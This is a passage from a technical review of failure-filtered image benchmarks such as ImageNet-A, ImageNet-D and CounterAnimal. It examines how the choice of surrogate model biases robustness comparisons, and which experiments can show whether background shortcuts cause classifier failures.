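Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is its accuracy on the new one. The function β gives the expected accuracy on the new test for a given standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues estimated it by fitting a line, on a transformed scale, to models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. If β predicts 70% for the model with 80% standard accuracy and 80% for the model with 90%, then the first has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −4 points.

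A method could raise this number by lowering standard accuracy more than it lowers accuracy on the new test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in acc₂ when a method is applied to an existing model. A useful method should improve both measures.

On ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, whose builders did not filter images by model failure, the line fits with r² values of 1.00 and 0.95. Most methods intended to improve robustness left models close to the line. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data.

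#### Two slopes instead of one

When accuracy on ImageNet-A is plotted against accuracy on ImageNet, the models form a line that bends at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the architecture the builders used as their surrogate. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A. For models above that accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet goes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

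The filter explains both slopes. It removed every photograph that ResNet-50 could classify, and weaker models seldom recognise the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, so their scores differ little. AlexNet even scores slightly higher on ImageNet-A than ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 is clearly the better classifier. Models somewhat stronger than ResNet-50 begin to recognise the photographs it narrowly missed, so scores rise quickly from near zero as models improve beyond ResNet-50. If the builders had used AlexNet as the surrogate, the bend would presumably be near AlexNet's accuracy.

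On the steep part of the curve, ordinary progress looks like a large gain in robustness. Suppose a new training method raises a model from 93% to 94% on ImageNet's photographs of the 200 classes, and from 10% to 18% on ImageNet-A. We would expect any ordinary model that improved by one point in this range to gain the same eight points on ImageNet-A, so the method has added nothing to effective robustness. On the flat part, a method that does improve robustness may leave the score near zero.

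Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines below and above ResNet-50, because a single line through all the models would give the most accurate ones a large effective robustness that comes from how the images were filtered.

Even a bent baseline can mislead when it is used to judge models of a different kind. OpenAI's largest CLIP model beat a ResNet-101 of equal ImageNet accuracy by about 74 percentage points on ImageNet-A. If that ResNet-101 represents the baseline, the whole gap counts as effective robustness. But the baseline at this accuracy comes from networks similar to the surrogate, and the filter had removed most of the images they would have classified correctly. CLIP may well be much more robust than those networks, but 74 points probably overstates its lead on unfiltered photographs. A control set of such photographs would give a fairer comparison.

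Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder kind of image. On the unfiltered sets, accuracy dropped less at first, but later models closed the gap more slowly.

### CounterAnimal and the choice of backgrounds

If filtering with an ImageNet classifier favors CLIP, filtering with CLIP might favor ImageNet classifiers. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, CounterAnimal, that shows this. They argued that researchers had mostly judged CLIP's robustness on test sets made with ImageNet models in mind, which could miss the misleading cues CLIP had learned from its own training data. CounterAnimal divides photographs of each of 45 kinds of animal into an easy and a hard group.

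#### How the groups were chosen

For each animal, Wang and colleagues downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs from iNaturalist, discarded mislabeled and unclear ones by hand, and labeled the background of the rest as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass or water. They then tested a single surrogate, a CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image network, on every background. The model was trained on LAION-400M, a large public collection of captioned images, and its prompts were "A photo of" followed by each of ImageNet's 1,000 class names.

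An animal stayed in the dataset if the surrogate's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. For polar bears these were snow (97.62%) and grass (70.91%).

This filter selects backgrounds rather than single photographs, so the surrogate still gets 36.95% on the hard groups, compared with 67.13% on the easy ones. Picking the best and worst of several groups exaggerates the difference. The groups average roughly 130 to 160 photographs. If an animal had five backgrounds with 130 photographs each, and the surrogate's true accuracy was 60% on all of them, chance alone would put the best and worst about ten points apart, so a threshold of five points is easy to pass.

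Chance is not the whole explanation, because other CLIP models drop too. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, trained on a different dataset, drops by 23.51 points, and a larger network trained on LAION-400M drops by 17.59. Wang and colleagues acknowledge some overfitting. When they averaged over OpenAI's 80 prompts, the surrogate's drop shrank from 30.18 to 23.46 points. For a few animals, some other CLIP models did better on the "hard" background.

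#### The comparison with another surrogate

Networks trained on ImageNet's labels lost less accuracy between the easy and hard groups than CLIP versions of the same networks. An earlier presentation of the project, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, announced as a surprising finding that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP. Wang and colleagues' appendix gives a reason for caution. They repeated the procedure with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate and called the result CounterAnimal-I. The table gives the drop from easy to hard in percentage points, using OpenAI's CLIP models:

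| Image network | CounterAnimal: CLIP | CounterAnimal: ImageNet labels | CounterAnimal-I: CLIP | CounterAnimal-I: ImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.3 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 27.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 19.1 | 13.6 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 19.8 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16.5 | 10.0 | 17.1 | 18.4 |

In every row, CLIP loses more accuracy than ImageNet models when the surrogate is CLIP, and less when the surrogate is an ImageNet model. Neither dataset can show which kind of model is more robust, because each was built using a surrogate of one of the two kinds being compared.

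The gap between the models is smaller after the reversal. If we exclude ResNet-50, the surrogate for CounterAnimal-I, CLIP's accuracy drops 5.5 to 8 points more than its ImageNet counterpart's on CounterAnimal, but only about 1 to 3 points less on CounterAnimal-I. The ImageNet models also remain more accurate on the hard photographs in both versions. They were trained on exactly these classes, so they start from a higher accuracy, and comparing only the drops ignores this difference.

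Wang and colleagues see the reversal as support for their method. They think models trained on different data learn different misleading cues, so a surrogate of each kind is needed to find them. For ostriches, for example, the hard background is water with the CLIP surrogate and rock with the ResNet-50. They also counted backgrounds among pictures retrieved from LAION-5B, a later and larger collection. For 36 of the 44 animals they list, the easy background was more common than the hard one. This fits the idea that CLIP relies on familiar settings, although some of the counts are tiny.

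#### Whether backgrounds explain the drop

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) later disputed that the drop measures reliance on backgrounds. It examined the errors of a CLIP ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal by hiding groups of similar patches from the model and measuring how much the image's match with the predicted class weakened. It then checked whether the most important patches lay on the animal or the background.

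The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Agarwal and colleagues traced 6.23% of the easy errors and 7.26% of the hard errors to the background. These background errors affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-percentage-point gap between the groups. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

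This method may miss some of the background's influence. A model can focus mainly on a jaguar's spots and still predict "cheetah" because of the grass. When the same researchers used an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes against new backgrounds, the model's accuracy fell by about 24 points on average, although the editing itself may have caused some of the drop.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a method that isolates the object before classifying it. For some CLIP models, the gap between the groups stayed almost the same, at around 10 points for one and 6 for another, so backgrounds alone cannot explain the gap for these models. Photographs taken against different backgrounds may also differ in distance and pose, as when a flamingo is flying rather than standing in water.

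Other tests favor CLIP. *From What to How* (2025) finds CLIP more resistant to misleading cues than linear classifiers, though worse with ambiguous class names and text inside images. Part of the test was based on 50 artifacts known from existing datasets, so the result may also depend on which models' weaknesses researchers had already catalogued.

### Should benchmarks use failure filtering at all?

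Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that collecting items that current models get wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good benchmark. They point out that any imperfect model could be given a test made entirely of its own errors. Such a test would be very hard for that model, whether or not the items were a reasonable sample of the task.

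Bowman and Dahl object mainly to the incentives that filtering creates. A new model can top a filtered leaderboard by making fewer errors than the surrogate or by making different ones, as model C did in the example at the start. Its errors on items the surrogate got right don't lower its score, because the filter has removed those items. A developer could exploit this by avoiding the surrogate's training data, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less. Bowman and Dahl warn that filtering rewards models for being "different without being better" and encourages false claims of progress.

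Another objection is that filtering narrows the test. Once the surrogate has mastered a skill, filtering removes the items that need it, even if the skill is essential to the task. A later model could then lose the skill without anyone noticing from its score.

#### The case for hard items

Defenders of filtering can reply that ordinary test sets no longer separate strong models. Bowman and Dahl largely agree and say that benchmarks must become much harder, much larger or both. A rise from 80% to 81% and one from 98% to 98.1% each remove one error in twenty, but they estimate that detecting the second takes about a hundred times as many items. The standard-error formula gives about twelve times as many if the scores are treated as independent, because scores near 100% vary less. Either increase would be expensive. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 questions with ten labels each would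 cost over a million dollars.

Whether filtering is a good way to save that money depends on how much it removes. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, the filtered sets were harder, and stronger models still mostly scored above weaker ones. On MNLI, filtering with the strongest surrogates left all the models with similar scores near chance, which removed the differences the test set was supposed to show. A builder can detect this by comparing the gaps between the target models' scores on the finished set with the standard error.

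The reply does not answer the objection about incentives. Making items hard for one surrogate does not make them equally hard for two target models of equal ability, and adding more such items does not correct this. Bowman and Dahl would rather make ordinary test sets harder by writing better questions, for example by having experts extend crowdsourced ones. They would keep adversarial methods for occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid questions that fool each of several systems. Each system would then face questions aimed at it, so the test would not be defined by one model's weaknesses.

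### Making the comparison fairer

#### More varied surrogates

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with several different models. This should reduce the penalty for any one model family, but it takes more computation and still selects disputed items.

Using several surrogates also works less well if an item is kept only when all of them fail. Each surrogate then scores zero, and models closely related to any surrogate are penalized relative to models unlike all of them. Averaging the surrogates' predictability scores is less strict, because an item can stay even if some surrogates get it right.

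*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measures how much accuracy each model loses on each class when a misleading cue is weak or absent. These losses had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of diverse models, so one model's losses predict about half of the variation in another's (0.69² ≈ 0.48). The rest differs from model to model, so the choice of surrogates could still affect a ranking.

#### Leaving out the surrogate's relatives

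Researchers can exclude surrogates and similar models from the comparison. Wang and colleagues used a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M as their surrogate for CounterAnimal, so they left out all ViT-B/32 networks and all models trained on LAION-400M when they studied how model size and training data affect performance on it.

On ImageNet-D, this rule would exclude every other OpenAI CLIP model, because three of the surrogates are OpenAI CLIP models. It would also exclude LLaVa and LLaVa-1.5, which use the surrogates' image encoders. A strict version of the rule would exclude networks trained on ImageNet's labels too, because they share their training data with the fourth surrogate.

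A builder can include more models by rebuilding the test set for each comparison. To compare a CLIP model with a ResNet, the builder would filter the images with surrogates related to neither, then test both models on the same remaining images. Giving each model its own version of the set would be a mistake, because one version might be harder.

When neither option is available, it still helps to check which models a result favors. The CLIP targets' lead on ImageNet-D is unlikely to come from the choice of surrogates, since most of those were CLIP models too. The ImageNet models' lead over CLIP models on CounterAnimal is more suspect, because the surrogate there was a CLIP model.

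#### Separate results for each surrogate

Builders could also publish a table with a row for each target and a column for each surrogate, as Phang and colleagues did for their 18 models. If one model beats another in every column, including the columns for surrogates that resemble neither model, the ranking is probably sound. The table would also show whether the order changes when the surrogate comes from the other family, as it does with CounterAnimal and CounterAnimal-I. A single average would hide that change and would depend on how many surrogates of each kind the builders included.

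If ImageNet-D included its unfiltered pool and each surrogate's predictions, anyone could rebuild the test set with any combination of the four surrogates, without new images. The extra work would be checking labels, because sets built with fewer surrogates would include images that nobody has inspected yet.

A dataset like CounterAnimal could be built without a surrogate. Wang and colleagues had already counted how often each background appears with each animal in a large collection of training images, and choosing common and rare backgrounds from such counts would test the same idea. The choice of collection would still matter, because a background that is rare in LAION may be common in ImageNet. A fair comparison would therefore need backgrounds that are rare in both.

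## How to tell whether a shortcut caused the failure

Either the water or the bench itself could have caused CLIP's mistake on the image of a bench in a swimming pool. To find out which, researchers have to change the image, for example by putting the same bench against a new background. Low accuracy alone doesn't show that a shortcut caused the failure, because the same filter lowered accuracy at least as much on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

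### Other explanations for the same mistake

Apart from wrong labels, at least five things other than a shortcut can make a model fail on an image with an odd background. Each one predicts a different result when somebody changes the image or asks people about it:

| Possible cause | How to check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Badly drawn or atypical object | Put the same object on a plain background | The model still gets it wrong |
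| Small or off-center object | Enlarge or center the object but keep the background | The model now gets it right |
| Several objects | Have people list everything in the picture | The model named something on the list |
| The generator's style | Use the same generator with a plain prompt, such as "A bench" | The model fails about as often |
| Real ambiguity | Have people choose a class without seeing the label | People disagree, or choose the model's answer |
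| Shortcut | Keep the object and change only the background | The model gets it right in an ordinary setting, and its wrong answers suit the odd one |

Two causes can contribute to the same failure. If a bench beside a pool is small in the image, the model has little information about the bench and may rely on the water instead. Either enlarging the bench or replacing the pool with a park would correct the mistake. Neither the bench's size nor the background is the single cause of that failure, but one can still measure how many failures each change removes.

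A mistake can depend on the background without being a shortcut. A busy background may hide the outline of the bench or otherwise interfere with recognition. A shortcut ties the background to a particular label, so it should affect *which* wrong answer the model gives. The model should mislabel a bench in a pool as something found at pools, and a bench on a badminton court as something found on courts. Clutter should produce wrong answers without this pattern.

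### Heatmaps and similar images

After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues describe why classifiers fail on ImageNet-A. They suggest that classifiers associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys. They also describe mistakes that do not involve the background, such as confusing digital clocks with keyboards.

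Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate some of these mistakes with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most raised the model's score for a class. A heatmap for "nail" that highlights the wood is evidence that the wood raised the score for "nail", but it does not show that the model would have recognised the real object without the wood. The researchers word their suggestions cautiously and give no counts.

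Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, drew 100 random images from ImageNet-A and made heatmaps for a ResNeXt-50, which got only 6% of them right. In about 70% of the failures, the heatmap for the predicted class did not overlap the labeled object. In one, the model classified a lynx on a wooden bridge as a "park bench", and the heatmap highlighted the bridge.

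Because the sample was random, the 70% is a fair estimate for ImageNet-A, but it does not measure how often the background caused the failure. A heatmap for a wrong answer will often miss the labeled object, whatever caused the mistake. If the lynx was too small for the model to recognise, for example, the model still had to output some label, and the evidence for "park bench" would be in the planks.

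For ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to a given test image. Some of the results had a similar background, and others showed an object that goes with the background. Zhang and colleagues present these as failures of the search, but again give examples without counts.

These matches may not be failures. Captions often mention the setting, so a model trained on captions should record the background as well as the object. ImageNet probably has no photograph of a plunger on a badminton court, so the closest match can show only a plunger or a court. Running the same search on generated images that CLIP classified correctly would help test whether the matches explain the mistakes. If the closest matches for those images also share the background, the matches do not explain the mistakes.

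Zhang and colleagues also asked MiniGPT-4 and LLaVa-1.5 to explain their wrong answers. The explanations are generated text too, and may not describe what produced the answers.

#### Why examples of failures cannot give a rate

To judge whether a feature such as grass in the background affects a model's failures, one needs the images the model got right as well as those it got wrong. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 photographs of animals, 300 of them taken on grass, and fails on 30 of those 300 and 70 of the other 700. The failures alone show only that grass appears in 30% of them. The failure rate is 10% both with and without grass, so there is no sign that grass made any difference.

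Every background image generated for ImageNet-D has an unusual background because the prompts asked for one, whether or not the models classified the image correctly. Before filtering, CLIP ViT-L/14 classified almost 96% of these images correctly. The backgrounds may have caused its errors on the other 4%, but confirming this would require knowing how often it fails on the same objects in ordinary settings, which Zhang and colleagues did not measure.

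### Cropping the background out of ImageNet-A

Li and colleagues also changed the images. They suspected that ImageNet-A's backgrounds were unusually large, cluttered or unfamiliar, and had ten volunteers draw a box around the labeled object in each photograph. They left out 127 photographs that showed several kinds of object or that the volunteers could not recognise. They cropped the other 7,373 to the box and gave them to classifiers without any further training:

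| Classifier | Original photographs | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.17% | 38.03% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% |

AdvProp is a training method that adds images altered by pixel attacks.

The ResNet-50 result warrants some caution because ImageNet-A was filtered using a ResNet-50. A model that starts at zero can only improve, so almost any change to the images would have raised its score a little. This effect is probably small, since a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues retrained from scratch scored only 2.17%. The other classifiers, which were not used in the filtering, gained 11 to 29 points.

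#### Background or size

Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object, because the classifier scales every crop up to the same input size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and gave each group to ResNet-50 at close to its original scale. Accuracy was 16.94%, compared with 25.17% for the enlarged crops. They attribute the rise from zero to 16.94% mainly to removing the background, and the further rise to 25.17% to enlarging the object.

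The control is inexact because the network accepted only certain input sizes, each double the one before, so an object could still grow to almost twice its original size. Enlargement may therefore also account for some of the 16.94%.

Size mattered most for small objects. Li and colleagues repeated the test with every input size doubled:

| Longer side of the object, as a share of the frame | Photographs | Near original scale | Doubled |
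|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.92% | 13.83% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.77% | 30.95% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.71% | 37.61% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.60% | 27.53% |
| Less than 1/16 | 118 | 0.85% | 6.78% |

For objects that took up an eighth to a sixteenth of the frame, accuracy more than tripled, even though the background was already gone. At least those failures were partly due to the objects' size.

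Li and colleagues also tested object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and label them. They trained detectors on ImageNet photographs with boxes and took the class of the most confident box as the answer. A detector built on ResNeXt-101 scored 22.31%, compared with 7.43% for the classifier alone at the same input resolution, so a model can find many of the objects without human help. But the detectors also learned from the boxes in their training data, so removing the background at test time is not the only difference between them and the classifier.

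Together these results are good evidence that the surroundings or the object's size contributed to many ImageNet-A failures, but weaker evidence of shortcuts, because cropping removes ordinary clutter and competing objects along with a misleading background. Li and colleagues also did not report whether the original wrong answers matched the images' settings.

#### What remained after cropping

ResNet-50 still failed on three quarters of the photographs after cropping. Li and colleagues removed the photographs it now got right and those with very small objects, then restored a normal amount of background around the rest. The best classifier they tested scored 49.57% on the remaining 3,286 photographs.

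They also tested people on 600 of them, a direct check for ambiguity. Four volunteers trained on 600 ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes, and the two who then reached 90% on ordinary photographs took the test, scoring 79.5% and 76.7%. At least one of them was right on 553 photographs (92%), so most can't be too ambiguous to label. Classifiers also did worse on the photographs the two people found harder, which suggests that some of the difficulty doesn't come from shortcuts.

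### Zooming in and out

Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, asked how many failures come from poor framing. They resized each photograph to 36 sizes and cut nine crops from each resized copy, one around each point of a three-by-three grid, for a total of 324 crops per photograph. They counted a photograph as solvable if a classifier labeled at least one of its crops correctly.

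By this measure, ResNet-50's score rose from 75.75% to 96.78% on ImageNet and from 0.21% to 66.68% on ImageNet-A. But 324 attempts give a model many chances to guess right. Taesiri and colleagues put the score for guessing at 32.4% with 1,000 classes and at 100% with ImageNet-A's 200. Those figures assume that no guess repeats. With independent guesses, they would be about 28% and 80%. Real models repeat guesses far more often than independent guessing would, so 66.68% is not necessarily worse than guessing, but it also does not measure the share of ImageNet-A failures that poor framing caused.

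Making the same change to every image avoids this problem. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A photograph and kept only the center, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.09% to 14.58%. Zooming in on the center improved every classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, but both zooming in and zooming out made CLIP worse. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that CLIP needs some background to recognise an object. Its accuracy also had more room to fall, because it started at 71%, far above ResNet-50's.

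They also tested a method that does not need to know the right answer. The classifier looks at many zoomed-in pieces and gives the class with the highest confidence in any of them:

| Classifier | ImageNet, ordinary crop | ImageNet, zoomed in | ImageNet-A, ordinary crop | ImageNet-A, zoomed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.75% | 73.24% | 0.21% | 16.11% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75% | 74.35% | 9.64% | 24.69% |
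| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03% | 70.01% | 71.28% | 76.57% |

The same zooming slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs but raised it on ImageNet-A, including for two models that had no part in the filtering. The gain therefore comes from something specific to ImageNet-A's photographs, not from zooming in general. One possible cause is clutter. Using an automatic detector with a list of 1,203 object names, Taesiri and colleagues found more objects per picture in ImageNet-A than in ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

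As with cropping, zooming changes the object's size and the amount of background together. Position seems to matter less than size for ImageNet-A, because its objects are mostly near the center. ResNet-50 scored about 25 points lower on ImageNet-A when zooming in on the least useful of the nine locations than when zooming in on the center. On ImageNet, the difference was only a few points.

#### ImageNet-Hard: the failures that zooming did not correct

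Taesiri and colleagues then built a test set from the images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 zoomed versions. They took the images from ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and several other ImageNet-style sets, including sketches and pictures with artificial fog or snow.

That left 13,925 images. Taesiri and colleagues removed 295 that were plainly unusable, such as an all-black picture labeled "great white shark". The lead author then flagged 3,133 doubtful labels for 41 students to vote on, which led to the 2,280 removals mentioned earlier. Finally, the team dropped 370 images from classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "tub" and "bathtub", leaving 10,980.

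Suppose CLIP calls a bench "swimming trunks" because of the water, but recognises the bench in a close-up that leaves out most of the water. ImageNet-D's filter keeps the original image, while ImageNet-Hard's removes it. ImageNet-Hard should therefore contain relatively few failures that depend on the background, at least for CLIP.

The remaining failures have a mixture of causes. Taesiri and colleagues had earlier examined the 0.39% of ImageNet photographs that none of the ImageNet-trained classifiers got right at any zoom. They sorted these photographs into four groups: too little visible information, rare forms of the object, illusions such as a shadow that resembles a staircase, and scenes with several objects. A classifier can fail on photographs in any of these groups without relying on a shortcut.

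The ImageNet-Hard paper also used a language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to sort the best classifier's mistakes on the dataset. It labeled 39.4% as "common" confusions between related classes and 60.6% as "rare" ones, such as a llama classified as "plectrum". The model was given only the two class names, without the images, so these percentages indicate how far apart the confused classes are but not what caused the mistakes.

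### Detectors that ignored the background

Another failure-filtered set gives evidence against backgrounds as the cause of failure. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran the detector EfficientDet-D7 on the training images of OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million photographs. The detector made mistakes with over 80% confidence in 43,860 photographs. Annotators then discarded drawings and images with wrong labels, blurred objects or partly hidden objects, which left 7,934 photographs.

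The surrogate detector's score was 74.5% lower on these photographs than on ordinary ones from MSCOCO, its training dataset. Part of this drop has a cause other than shortcuts. The detector can output only 80 classes, and many of the photographs show objects outside those classes, such as a shark that it labeled an airplane. When Lau and colleagues stopped counting mistakes on such objects, the score rose from 13.6 to 26.6, which was still about half of the 53.4 it scored on MSCOCO.

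They then changed the background of each photograph. They used another detector, Mask R-CNN, to cut out the object it was most confident about and pasted that object onto six new backgrounds: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain and sky. The detector's confidence in its answer changed little on average for both filtered and ordinary photographs.

Lau and colleagues conclude that detectors make too little use of the background. A detector that took it into account might have been less confident that an underwater object was an airplane. If they are right, removing the background would not have corrected the mistake, because the detector needed to use more of it.

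To find out what the detector used, Lau and colleagues swapped randomly chosen patches inside the object's box three times, which left its shape barely recognisable. They repeated this ten times for each object. EfficientDet-D7's confidence fell only modestly, and it still labelled a shuffled shark "airplane". They take this as a sign that the detector relies on local texture and small parts.

Unlike the ImageNet-A experiments, both tests were also run on photographs that nobody had filtered by failure. Lau and colleagues found similar results there, which suggests that these detectors generally rely on texture. If so, that reliance cannot by itself explain why they failed on the filtered photographs and succeeded on the others. The background test has another weakness, because the objects a detector is most confident about are probably those that depend least on their surroundings.

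The contrast with ImageNet-A may come from training, since detectors learn from boxes that show where each object is, while classifiers learn to connect a whole picture with a label. A finding about shortcuts in one kind of model therefore may not apply to the other.

### What training on generated images taught a classifier

Zhang and colleagues' training experiment, mentioned earlier, provides indirect evidence about ImageNet-D. They took a ResNet18 that had already trained on ImageNet and trained it for ten more rounds with different extra images. The extra sets were equally large, with the same number of images per class, and the original ImageNet images stayed in the training data throughout:

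| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.6% |
| 111,098 ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.4% |
| 111,098 generated images that the surrogates got right | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

The score may have risen because the classifier learned to ignore nuisances such as the background. In the generated images, nearly every object appears with nearly every background, so a badminton court barely helps predict the class. If that is why the score rose, shortcuts caused many of the original failures.

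The classifier may instead have learned what Stable Diffusion's pictures look like, since the test images come from the same generator and use the same objects and prompts. If so, the low original score partly reflects an unfamiliar style.

ObjectNet can help to decide between these two explanations because its images are photographs. Learning to ignore backgrounds should raise accuracy on them, but familiarity with the generator's style should not. Accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 4.61 points with the generated images and by 3.27 points with ordinary ImageNet photographs. The advantage of the generated images was therefore only 1.34 points, compared with about 17.5 points on ImageNet-D.

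That calculation may undervalue the generated images. The ImageNet photographs also raised accuracy on ImageNet by 4.10 points, while the generated images raised it by only 0.88. A classifier that improves in general should also improve on ObjectNet. If the ObjectNet gain follows the ImageNet gain at the same rate for both sets of images, general improvement would explain about 0.7 of the generated images' 4.61-point gain on ObjectNet, leaving nearly four points unexplained. This is a rough estimate because the rate comes from a single comparison.

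By either calculation, most of the gain on ImageNet-D did not carry over to real photographs. This favors the style explanation, but not decisively. ObjectNet has few objects with odd textures, such as freckled spatulas or leather ladles, and it varies the viewpoint, which was not deliberately varied in the generated images. So a classifier could have learned to ignore odd textures and still have gained little on ObjectNet.

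The generated images were also new, while the extra ImageNet photographs were presumably repeats, since all of ImageNet was already in the training data. Zhang and colleagues report one trained model per set, and another training run could change a gap as small as 1.34 points.

Three additions would separate the two readings better:

- Train on the same number of images from plain prompts, such as "A spatula". They share the generator's style but have no added nuisance. If they raise the score on ImageNet-D almost as much, style explains most of the gain.
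- Train with half of the backgrounds and test on the other half, to see whether the classifier ignores backgrounds in general or only those it has seen.
- Test on images from a different generator with the same objects and nuisances. A gain that comes from Stable Diffusion's style should mostly disappear.

### Changing only the background

The most direct test compares two images in which the object's pixels are identical and only the nuisance differs. It should start from images that were not selected because a model got them wrong. Changing a word in a Stable Diffusion prompt does not produce such a pair, because the program redraws the object, such as a bench, along with the background, such as a pool.

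#### Ordinary photographs with parts covered

Taesiri and colleagues ran a simple version on unfiltered ImageNet photographs. They covered everything either outside or inside the existing boxes around the objects. With the background covered, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.75% to 68.02%, but CLIP ViT-L/14's fell only from 75.03% to 74.46%. With the object covered, ResNet-50 still labeled 6.18% of the photographs correctly and CLIP 9.49%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

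Backgrounds contain cues that models can use, but these cues alone are enough to classify fewer than one photograph in ten. The figures are approximate because a blank rectangle still reveals the object's size and proportions, and a covered photograph looks unlike anything in the training data.

#### ImageNet-E

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed backgrounds without leaving blank areas. They started with 4,352 photographs of animals from 373 ImageNet classes and made 11 edited versions of each, for a total of 47,872 images. The edits changed the background or the animal's size, position or direction.

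A diffusion model redraws the background. To protect the animal, the program puts it back after every step of noise removal:

image = M · animal + (1 − M) · new background.

The mask M is 1 for pixels on the animal and 0 elsewhere. At each step, the program adds as much noise to the animal as the background still has, which blends the two more smoothly than pasting. In tests of edits to the animal's size, the Fréchet inception distance was 32.59 with this method and 50.64 with pasting (lower is better).

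They adjusted the complexity of the backgrounds, measured as the total strength of the coarse and fine patterns in the picture. Making the background more complex lowered top-1 accuracy by 9.23 points on average across the tested models. Agarwal and colleagues' background edits, described earlier, lowered one CLIP model's accuracy by about 24 points. Both drops are much smaller than the 40 to 60 points that CLIP models and ordinary classifiers lose on ImageNet-D.

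The comparison is loose, because a more complex background is not the same as an unlikely one, and the ImageNet-D drops also include the effect of switching to generated images. ImageNet-E's 9-point drop could come from clutter alone, without any shortcut. Another of its background edits uses adversarial guidance instead of complexity, which presumably brings a surrogate model back into the design, so results from that edit belong in a separate column.

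#### A small example

Suppose somebody takes 1,000 objects and shows each one in a park and in a swimming pool, with identical object pixels. A model gives these answers:

| | Right in the pool | Wrong in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in the park** | 880 | 70 |
| **Wrong in the park** | 20 | 30 |

The model scores 95% with the park background and 90% with the pool background, so the pool background lowers its accuracy by 5 points, with a standard error of about 0.9 points. If a builder kept only the pool images this model got wrong, the set would contain 100 images, all with an odd background, and the model would score zero on it.

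The model also failed on 30 of those 100 objects in the park, so the pool isn't needed to explain those failures. The pool seems to have caused the other 70, but some answers change whenever anything in an image changes. To measure this, the builder also shows the model each object in a second park. Suppose the model gets 20 objects right in the first park but wrong in the second, and another 20 wrong in the first but right in the second. Then about 20 of the 70 failures would probably have happened in any new setting, leaving about 50 that the pool caused.

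The wrong answers show whether those 50 involve a shortcut. If many of them are "swimming trunks" or other things found at pools, and the model labels the same objects as rackets on a badminton court, it is using the setting to choose its answer. If the wrong answers vary widely in both settings, clutter or poor contrast is a more likely cause. An empty pool is another check, because a model that relies on the water should answer "swimming trunks" even without a bench.

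Testing whether odd backgrounds caused the failures requires a control when the images have already passed a failure filter. The surrogates score zero on these images, so any change can only raise their accuracy. Replacing an odd background with an ordinary one would therefore seem to help even if backgrounds had no effect. A suitable control is an equally large but irrelevant change, such as swapping one odd background for another. Only a gain larger than the control's is evidence that ordinary backgrounds help.

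Textures and materials are harder to test this way because they are part of the object. Turning a metal ladle into a painted one changes the pixels that the background test holds fixed, and a generator may also alter the ladle's shape. One solution is to render a three-dimensional model of the ladle with different surfaces, keeping the shape, size and viewpoint the same. People would still have to name the rendered objects without seeing the label, since an odd enough material can make an object hard for anyone to recognise.
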